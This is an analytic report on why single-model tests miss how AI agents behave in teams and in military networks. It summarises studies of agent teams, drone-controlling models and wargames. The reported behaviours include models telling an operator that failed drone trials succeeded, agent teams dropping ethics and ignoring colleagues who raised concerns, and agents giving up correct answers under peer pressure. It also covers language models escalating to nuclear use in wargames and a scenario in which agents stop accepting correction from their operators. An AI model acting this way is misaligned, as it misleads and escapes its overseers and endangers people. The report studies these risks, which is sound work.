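The bias came from how agents used their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that failed to match with Q and then with M went back to Q on its third turn 45 percent of the time. An agent that failed with M first and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time. The differences canceled out until the third turn, so a tester who checked only the first or second move would have called the model neutral.

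A more thorough component test could have found this. With two letters, each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so five games have 1,024 possible histories, and a tester could try them all. With ten letters, each game has 100 possible outcomes, so five games have 10 billion possible histories. The group's play determines which of these occur.

Ashery and colleagues also started groups in full agreement on one of the two letters, then added agents that always used the other, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the less popular letter dropped it without any added agents. In the other cases, the share needed ranged from 2 percent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the starting letter. These are old models playing a game with no right answer, so the percentages mean little for a command post.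 It matters more that the agents were neutral when tested and then developed a preference once they had a shared history.

### Misread handoffs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They used six expert annotators and more than 200 tasks to identify 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design of the team, agents working at cross-purposes, and missing or inadequate checks of the result. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't establish that connecting the agents caused the failures, since an agent working alone can also skip a check.

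In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each added a feature to the same program, and the two features could conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

Handoffs between a model and ordinary software can fail too. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes trials in which language models commanded drones through a server. Of 123 failed trials, the models reported 62 to the operator as successes. In 30 of those 62, the server had written the false success message and the model repeated it. In 18 other failures, the error was plainly visible, and the models made no false claims. A tester who gave these models accurate messages might therefore correctly conclude that they report failures honestly, but miss that the drone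 system can still report failures as successes.

Such failures are also hard to notice. Faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which each agent used the previous one's output. In one case, the later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the first had found any real evidence.

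### Safety rules that no agent applies

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to weigh safety against other goals, and they usually test this behavior on one model at a time. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether the results hold for teams of agents. They gave single agents and teams ten consulting assignments and two programming tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics, with 15 runs per consulting assignment and 50 per programming task.

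On the consulting assignments, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher than a single agent on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more assignments, but 78 percent of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. A language model assigned these scores. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found a smaller gap in the same direction.

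The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided up the work, and an agent that was asked only for financial projections produced them without considering who might be harmed. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the other agents ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the senders.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in consulting and in one of the programming tasks, but it was unchanged in the other programming task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

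In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues followed up with newer models and looked for a cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so meeting the first goal required treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up.

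The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, running each model about 30 times in each arrangement. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer could not have predicted either result from the model's overall ability or from how well it performed when working alone.

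Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Each programmer finished an assigned module, and often nobody ran the whole program on real data or fixed the harm that such a run revealed. Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association that relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker on the news task.

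Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Nobody has that role in the invented air-defense chain. The contractor is responsible for the classifier and the joint command for the fusion node, but no one is responsible for the number of friendly aircraft that the two systems together label hostile.

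### Conformity

An agent may also abandon a correct answer when other agents disagree with it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 models each answered questions alone, then answered again after being told that several other models agreed on a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8 percent of multiple-choice questions and 71 percent of questions that required them to recall a fact in their own words.

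A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a group disagrees with it, because the group is often correct. As the paper's title indicates, training or prompting a model to resist wrong peers tends to make it less willing to accept correct ones. A military user has to choose how strongly the model should resist, and the best choice depends on how often the other systems are right, which testing the model alone cannot show.

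Larger models may conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports on 12 models, each tested with seven peers. When all seven peers were wrong, the small models gave in 28 percent of the time and the large ones 7 percent. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally greatly reduced conformity. The small models still gave in 25 percent of the time with two allies, but only 3.5 percent with four, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. They were in effect following the majority, which is dangerous in a network where several models' answers can depend on the same radar report.

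A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it will give in to other agents. Among four models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8 to 90 percent, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave in far less often than a newer one with 27 billion. Agents that gave in could still show signs of their original view in their internal activity, so agreement in a team's messages may hide evidence that one member still has.

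In most of these tests, the researchers scripted the peers' answers, so they tested models individually for a tendency that matters only in groups. There is less evidence from agents that talk to one another. In the forecasting experiment, one market's correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticized one another's forecasts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes false consensus that arises this way from agreement among agents that share a model and therefore its errors. Both can occur at once, and they look the same from outside.

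### When teams amplify errors and when they catch them

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of team designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, making 260 combinations. Most benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks per combination, and two used 20. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computing power than an agent working alone.

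| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Success on all six benchmarks | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent agents | Nobody; a program joins their answers | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Centralized team | Each agent with a coordinator | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralized team | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
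| Hybrid team | Each agent with a coordinator and some peers | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Teams made almost no difference on average across the benchmarks, but they did much better than single agents on some and much worse on others. They helped with financial analysis, which divides into parts that agents can do at the same time, such as reading company filings and following the news. They did worse at crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, where the steps depend on one another and dividing them among agents mostly added messages. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Newer models exceed that rate on many more tasks, so they may gain less from working in teams.

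The paper reports that independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. These figures measure extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. The paper reports that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in its table give 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for a centralized team.

Teams in which the members or a coordinator checked the agents' reasoning still made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made slightly more. Centralized teams were especially good at keeping track of facts established earlier. The hybrid teams' extra links caused more misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent for the centralized teams.

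*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how one false statement spreads through a team. In each round, an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ, and each link passes it on with probability β. The error spreads at first if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent talks to every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. Suppose agents correct the error 40 percent of the time each round. In a team of nine, it spreads if each link passes it on more than 5 percent of the time, while in a team of four the threshold is 13 percent. The condition resembles a loop gain above 1, with the links supplying the gain and the corrections reducing it.

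In the experiments behind this model, errors spread quickly through teams organized around a hub. This result and the finding that coordinators keep errors from spreading can both be true if the coordinators' roles differed. A coordinator that checks incoming work can stop a member's mistake, but one that accepts the mistake, or makes its own, passes it to the whole team. The Patriot battalion's command center accepted and passed on a mistake in 2003 when it adopted one battery's missile label.

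Coupling unreliable agents can also produce a very reliable system. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the MAKER system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Separate agents proposed each move and voted on it. An agent that chose the right move 99.9 percent of the time would have almost no chance of finishing alone. If several such agents vote, their errors are independent, and the first move to get three votes wins, the chance of a wrong move at each step falls to about one in 100 million. The team would then finish without a mistake about 99 percent of the time.

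The puzzle suits this method because each move has one correct answer, which an agent can find with little context. The method also depends on agents making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### Drift, and risks that rest on scenarios

Agents that work together for weeks might gradually depart from their instructions as their notes and habits accumulate. The evidence for this drift is much weaker than for the other mechanisms. *Agent Drift* (2026) quantifies it, but using a theoretical framework and simulated data rather than observations of working agents. The naming game shows that shared history can change what agents do, though it lasted only a few dozen rounds and its agents remembered only five games. Richard and colleagues recommend monitoring for drift after deployment, which is a sensible precaution even without proof that drift is common.

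Two surveys catalog the wider set of risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists risk factors such as network effects and destabilizing dynamics. Its case studies include the German retail gasoline market, where pricing algorithms appear to have colluded. Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS derived their risk categories from existing examples and two invented scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a social welfare system. Scenarios can suggest what to test and show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

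Studies of coding teams and of false statements now provide experimental support for miscoordination and the spread of errors. There is strong evidence of destabilizing feedback in financial markets but much less in language models. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) describes a military version in which one compromised agent behaves oddly and its peers respond defensively. Their behavior also looks odd and provokes more defensive responses, until the group no longer accepts correction from its operators. Each step is plausible, but the paper argues for this scenario without testing it experimentally.

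### A simulated perimeter defense

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes the experiment closest to air defense. In 40-second simulations, four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a protected area. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made decisions for both sides once per second.

The researchers compared three ways of organizing the defenders. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned everyone's tasks. In the consensus team, each model adjusted its own bids for tasks, and a conventional auction algorithm then assigned them. In the independent team, each defender took the task it had bid highest for. Testing all three teams with 30 starting positions, two numbers of intruders and five network conditions took 900 episodes.

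In episodes without falsified reports, intruders got through 15 percent of the time against the consensus team, 29 percent against the independent team and 32 percent against the commander team. All three teams used the same model, so any test of the model alone would have given them the same score. Part of the difference came from the auction, which stopped two defenders from chasing the same intruder.

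The commander team's performance also dropped most when the network got worse. Its breach rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages disappeared in bursts, 12 points when one defender falsified its reports, and 18 points when radio range was short. The consensus team's rate never changed by more than 5 points. Giving the small model more control over the bids raised the consensus team's breach rate by 38 points. Much of that team's strength therefore came from an algorithm that limited what the model could do.

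In another test, the researchers disguised the intruders as birds. A more capable model stopped pursuing them in about 60 percent of its decisions, and the disguise also worked on the small model. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions cut the more capable model's rate to between 0 and 25 percent, but such a warning helps only if someone has anticipated the trick.

Malicious members can also disrupt groups of drones that coordinate by exchanging proposals. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025), ten simulated drones run by language models held formation well until the researchers added malicious drones, which badly disrupted it. A filter that smoothed out inconsistent signals restored most of the formation.

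### From the laboratory to a military network

These experiments refute the assumption that a group of AI models always behaves like its members. Teams behaved differently from single agents, and one well-measured difference is enough to show that tests of single models are insufficient, for military networks as much as for consulting firms.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to military systems. On the sepsis task alone, the gap ranged from 1 to 59 points among five models from one company. The tasks were also designed to create conflicts, since no program could meet both sepsis goals. An armed force that gives its systems compatible goals and clear authority might see much smaller gaps.

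Other differences probably make the laboratory results too favorable. The agents usually had the same owner and ran on the same model, and their messages arrived intact. Ullah and colleagues did degrade the network, but their defenders were points on a flat plane with error-free sensors, and the simulation paused while the models generated their answers. A typical answer took 2 seconds, but only 0.1 seconds of simulated time passed. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second would therefore move 25 meters during an answer instead of 500. The researchers say that their setup does not represent a deployed system.

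None of these teams included trained officers, who might catch an error the models missed or trust the models' agreement too much. Most of the messages were also free text, whereas a radar and a fusion node exchange numbers in fixed formats, which leave less room for misreading. The results therefore apply most directly to the decision aid and to any other language models it works with.

The experiments are also too small to detect effects that would matter in air defense. Thirty runs are enough to find a gap of 35 points, but in the invented chain, stale tracks raised the false-hostile rate only from 0.1 to 0.595 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, a tester would need about 2,200 friendly aircraft in each condition. With 30 in each, the tester would most likely see no false label in either condition.

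## When opposing forces' automated systems meet

Unlike allies, opponents cannot connect their systems to test how they behave together, yet these systems also act on one another's outputs. When two fleets come within range, each side detects the other's aircraft on radar, uses jammers to alter what the other's receivers detect, and runs software that responds to what its own sensors pick up. Echoes, radio emissions and eventually gunfire carry information between the two forces, even though no data link joins them.

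Together, the opposing forces meet both of Maier's criteria for a system of systems, because each is useful without the other and separate organizations run them. They are closest to the virtual type, in which nobody is in charge, though even that stretches the usual definition because nobody connected the two forces to do a job. Their joint behavior still comes from interactions between parts, and nobody designed the combination, owns it or can assemble it for a test.

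Each side can test its own systems against a simulated opponent, but it has to guess the opponent's rules, which the opponent has good reasons to hide. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits an automated system's predictable habits. Armed forces also reserve some radar and jamming modes for war, so years of watching a rival's equipment may not reveal how it will fight. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. Leys also doubts that experience will help much, because both sides keep fielding new systems, and an encounter between two old ones may be of little use in predicting how their successors will behave. Even an honest test report from a rival would cover only that rival's side of the interaction.

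### Two sensible alert rules

Suppose two navies, Red and Blue, each have software that sets an alert level from 0 (routine patrols) to 5 (weapons fire automatically at any hostile track in range). Red's rule is to match Blue's level. Blue has fewer ships and cannot risk being less prepared, so its rule is to stay at 0 while Red is at 0 and otherwise to go one level above Red. Each side takes ten seconds to detect a change and respond.

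Both rules pass a test against a passive opponent, which holds its level regardless of what the system under test does. If a simulated Blue is at level 3, Red goes to 3 and stays there. If a simulated Red is at level 1, Blue goes to 2 and stays there. When the simulated opponent returns to 0, so does the system under test.

Now a faulty sensor briefly shows Red that Blue has gone to level 1, and Red matches it. Ten seconds later Blue goes to 2. By then the sensor is working again and correctly shows Blue at 2, so Red goes to 2 and Blue to 3. Both sides are at level 5 eighty seconds after Red's first move. Each side's records show that the other moved first.

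Lowering the level again is harder. If Red's commander lowers it to 3 and then returns control to the software, Blue drops only to 4, Red matches it, and both climb back to 5. Lowering it to 0 works, but the commander has to hold Red there by hand for at least ten seconds while Blue is still at 5. An officer who does not know Blue's rule cannot know that Blue will follow.

The climb depends on both sides' rules. If Blue only matched Red, the levels would not rise above 1. Red's engineers therefore cannot tell whether their rule is safe by examining it alone.

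### The flash war argument

The term "flash war," modeled on the 2010 flash crash, describes a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can intervene. The argument that one could happen begins with each side automating its responses because waiting for a person would be dangerous. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry as a last defense against missiles and that crews can set to fire by itself.

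Once both sides automate, their systems may exchange several moves before anyone has understood the first. Scharre measures the danger by how much damage a system can do after it goes wrong and before a person corrects it. If people take just as long to react, a faster exchange does more damage. Some writers expect combat in general to become too fast for people to follow. According to CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre wrote the 2016 report, Chinese scholars call that point a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

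The systems also misinterpret each other's actions. An accident, a precaution and the start of an attack can look the same from outside, and asking the other side may not help. Scharre cites the night of September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The Soviets could have called Washington on the hotline, but the United States would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one.

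Finally, nobody can halt both sides at once because, as Scharre points out, war, unlike a stock market, has no arbiter to call "time out". *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 Defense One essay, describes how cyber defenses that hit back could escalate a conflict. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's software traces the intrusion and attacks A's computers, and A's software retaliates. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds, and the software widens its retaliation to new networks. If B's operators notice and stop their side's attacks, A's continue, so whichever side stops first is exposed. The essay adds that hacking back was not US policy and would be extremely difficult.

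Keeping a person in the process may not solve this. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* that commanders with only minutes to decide will tend to defer to the machine. They also expect military AI to try to win the current engagement, so escalation can look like the best move for each side even when it leaves both worse off.

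The historical evidence is weaker than the reasoning. The automated systems that interacted in the flash crash did not involve weapons. The 1983 alarm did involve nuclear weapons, but it came from a single faulty system that was not reacting to anything American forces had done. No public record describes a battle that two sides' automated systems escalated by themselves, so most of the evidence comes from games.

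### A wargame with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which the United States, Japan and South Korea faced China, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounts the game move by move.

In a wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. A Chinese AI system then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at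 the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND lists among the game's results inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa account shows misreading more clearly than speed as a cause. The fastest systems in the game, the automatic missile defenses, provoked no reaction when the allies switched them on. The escalation came from a machine's plan that the other side could not interpret, and from attacks on unmanned craft that China may have considered low-risk because nobody would die.

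RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, as was mostly true of the allies in the game, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, which was closer to China's position. A single game cannot establish either point, and the participants' ideas about how such machines would behave shaped the outcome.

### Language models as national leaders

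Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge instead. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation in a similar wargame with two simple, nontechnical changes.

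In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons against military targets, and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

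The most useful result for a tester is how much the outcome depended on which models were playing. In one scenario, allies were watching to see whether each leader would stand firm. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Its game against Claude Sonnet 4 lasted 19 turns and escalated to a nuclear attack on a homeland base. The game between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a threat to destroy major cities. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against copies of itself would have seen a long stalemate. However, each result comes from a single game, and a repeat might have gone differently.

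GPT-5.2's behavior also changed with the scenario. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games, about the level of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline it was 900, above the level of threatening to strike cities. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different crises, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

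The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more severe one, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out nuclear war and an accident escalated it to that level. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once.

### Whether the games made the models escalate

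Payne's rules rewarded aggression by giving territory to the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore lost territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. In one scenario, both leaders received instructions that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A LessWrong critic objects, in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, to both the link between aggression and winning and the forced jumps in escalation caused by accidents.

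In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one country, Red, more tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

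Each version was run only a few times, so this result justifies a proper experiment but doesn't settle the question. League and Dawson say they cannot tell whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves made their early games calmer than Payne's. Their last change suggests it was the missing goals, since the players were already writing their moves freely. They also warn that repeating a game many times with one model measures that model's bias more precisely but does not remove it.

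In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without a live opponent. They asked each model standalone multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

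This is a component test, and it gives a very different impression from Payne's 20 games out of 21. Some of the gap is simple repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47,

or 47 percent. The rest must come from the rules, the instructions, the different models and the way the players reacted to each other, and the two studies cannot separate these.

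Jensen and colleagues show that the prompt is only part of the explanation. Given identical questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models. The country a model advised had a larger effect. The rate averaged 10 percent for the United States and 31 percent for North Korea, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

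The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. An intelligence agency with a copy of its rival's model would still need many runs to learn the model's tendencies, and would also need the rival's instructions.

If escalation comes from goals and deadlines instead of the model itself, that is only partly reassuring for a military, because real orders contain both. Commanders can rewrite the instructions for their own systems but will rarely know the opponent's.

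### How much time there is to decide

Missiles and ships take time to travel, however fast the software is. The table shows how many moves the two sides could complete in two minutes, the time a person is assumed to need to understand what is happening and step in.

| Type of exchange | Assumed time per move | Moves completed in two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cyber defenses | 1 second | 120 |
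| Small drones 300 meters apart, flying at 30 meters per second | 10 seconds | 12 |
| A cruise missile's last 20 kilometers, at 270 meters per second | 74 seconds | 1 |
| A cruise missile fired from 500 kilometers away, at the same speed | 31 minutes | 0 |
| A warship moving 100 kilometers at 30 knots | 1.8 hours | 0 |

The flash war argument is strongest in the first two rows. In cyber operations, both the attack and the response are software, so nothing physical slows the exchange. According to Sasakawa's analysis, defenders will unavoidably leave people out of these decisions. The difficulty of tracing an attack limits the danger, because software that cannot identify its attacker has nobody to strike back at, though it may instead strike the wrong party. Close-range drones are slower but still leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The damage may stay local unless other forces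 treat the fight as a signal to join in.

Missile defense has to be fast, but an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile does not attack whoever launched it, so the other side has little to respond to. The defense creates a feedback loop between the two sides if it shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake, or if its software passes the launch site's location to a battery that fires back automatically.

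The argument is weakest for the bottom rows of the table. Leaders have time to ask for more evidence while a fleet approaches, and even half an hour, though short, is longer than any software needs. But travel time slows only physical moves. In the alert example, both navies went from alert level 0 to 5 in less than a minute and a half without any ship changing position. A commander who arrives after two minutes has plenty of time, but sees on the screen only that the opponent is at its highest alert level, not that the commander's own side helped cause it.

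### Choosing to be slower

States can also decide not to automate a response. In the alert example, either navy could stop the climb on its own. If Blue required an officer's approval to go above level 2, both sides would stop at 2. If Red had that rule instead, Red would stop at 2 and Blue at 3. An agreement between the navies would help but is not necessary. The rule works only if the officer does not simply approve whatever the software recommends.

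The usual argument against restrictions is that the slower side loses. In RAND's game, the allies' more cautious approach left China to choose when to escalate, according to the Sasakawa account. This disadvantage is real, and greatest where a delay of seconds decides the fight, but it may not be the same for every restriction. Breaking Defense reports on another tabletop wargame, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The experts in it thought new safety rules for drones and unmanned ships would be worth adopting even if China rejected or broke them, because such rules reduce accidents and unwanted escalation for the side that follows them.

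States are especially willing to accept slower decisions when nuclear weapons are involved. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons. The most widely discussed simulations therefore put language models in the role that governments are least willing to give them. Fast exchanges involving cyber defenses and small drones have received less attention, but they could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. If two sides' cyber defenses widened their retaliation until it disabled a missile-warning network, the leaders who lost the network might have half an hour to decide, with less information, whether a first strike was coming.

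## What a component test can certify

A component's test results apply in an assembled force only if the other components give it inputs like those used in the test. Engineers can write this condition as an assume-guarantee contract, a statement that the component will do G if its inputs and surroundings satisfy A.

### Joining one contract to the next

Suppose part 1's contract guarantees G1 if assumption A1 about its inputs holds. When A1 fails, the contract requires nothing, so the part can go badly wrong and still meet it. To use G1 in an argument about the whole system, someone has to show that the other parts and the outside world make A1 true.

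In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The perception system guarantees that its estimate of the distance to the car ahead is accurate to within a set error. The control system guarantees full braking whenever that estimate falls below a danger threshold, and the brakes guarantee a certain loss of speed. Each guarantee meets the next part's assumption, and a formal proof links the guarantees to the requirement that the car keep its distance.

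If the parts meet their contracts only most of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. Two parts that meet their contracts in 99 and 98 percent of runs will both do so in at least 97 percent (0.99 + 0.98 − 1). This holds even if the failures are not independent, because the worst case is that they never coincide. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the rule to a caregiving robot with three safety layers, using illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent. The chance that all three work is at least 77 percent, while multiplying the rates, which assumes independent failures, gives 79 percent.

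When every step must succeed, an engineer therefore doesn't need to assume that failures are independent, an assumption that common-cause failures undermine in redundant checks. But both percentages must apply to the same runs of the whole system. An engineer can use a rate measured on hand-picked inputs only if the system receives the same mix of inputs in service.

### When each assumption rests on the other guarantee

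The fusion node and the decision aid in the invented air-defense chain can influence each other. Suppose the node guarantees at most five false hostile tracks if the aid's threat level stays at 1 or below, and the aid guarantees a threat level of at most 1 if there are at most five such tracks. Both contracts can hold while the network stays at threat level 4 with 30 false tracks, because the condition for each guarantee is not met.

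Engineers can rule this out by reasoning forward in time. Suppose both values start low, and each part's output depends only on what it received earlier. If each part keeps its guarantee for one step after its assumption last held, neither can be the first to fail, so both guarantees hold indefinitely. But if a sensor fault pushes the number of false tracks above five for even one turn of the radar, this reasoning no longer applies, and the contracts don't require either value to come down again. Research on contracts often leaves out such loops. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) reviews earlier methods for finding assumptions automatically, most of which use rules without circular dependence.

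### What a learned model can guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove that a short piece of ordinary code meets its contract for every possible input. They can rarely do this for a large neural network, so they test it on a sample of inputs and report a failure rate. That rate depends on the mix of inputs in the sample as well as on the model.

Suppose the second classifier in the chain, which labels fused tracks, is tested on 10,000 friendly aircraft and wrongly labels 10 of them hostile, an error rate of 0.1 percent. Three of the errors are among the 9,000 aircraft in level flight, and seven are among the 1,000 descending steeply. Beside an airfield where nearly every friendly aircraft is descending steeply to land, the error rate would be about 0.7 percent. *CUBICS* (2026), which deals with learned components in self-driving vehicles, replaces the single overall rate with a separate one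 for each kind of situation.

Predicting how reliable a component will be in a new environment was already a problem before machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Engineers at the time had no way to measure how demanding an environment was, so they could not use test results from one site to predict failures at another.

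Some evidence carries over when a system's context changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. In the paper's example, if an assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season can replace about 120 in the new one. A military system usually moves to less favorable conditions, from a test range to a war in which an enemy chooses some of the inputs. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, and extending it to software updates is still future work.

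### Where the argument breaks in the air-defense chain

The table gives one plausible contract for each part of the chain and shows whether anything ensures that the contract's assumption holds. The first row covers the original radar classifier, which scores echoes before fusion.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Does anything ensure the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier | Aircraft and jamming resemble the test recordings | At most 1% of friendly aircraft score above 0.9 | No; the enemy influences both |
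| Fusion node | At most 1% of friendly aircraft score above 0.8 | At most 2% of tracks are doubled or misidentified | No; the classifier's guarantee is about scores above 0.9 |
| Decision aid | Every track is fresh, and each object has only one | The most serious threat comes first in 95% of lists | No; the node may send stale and doubled tracks |
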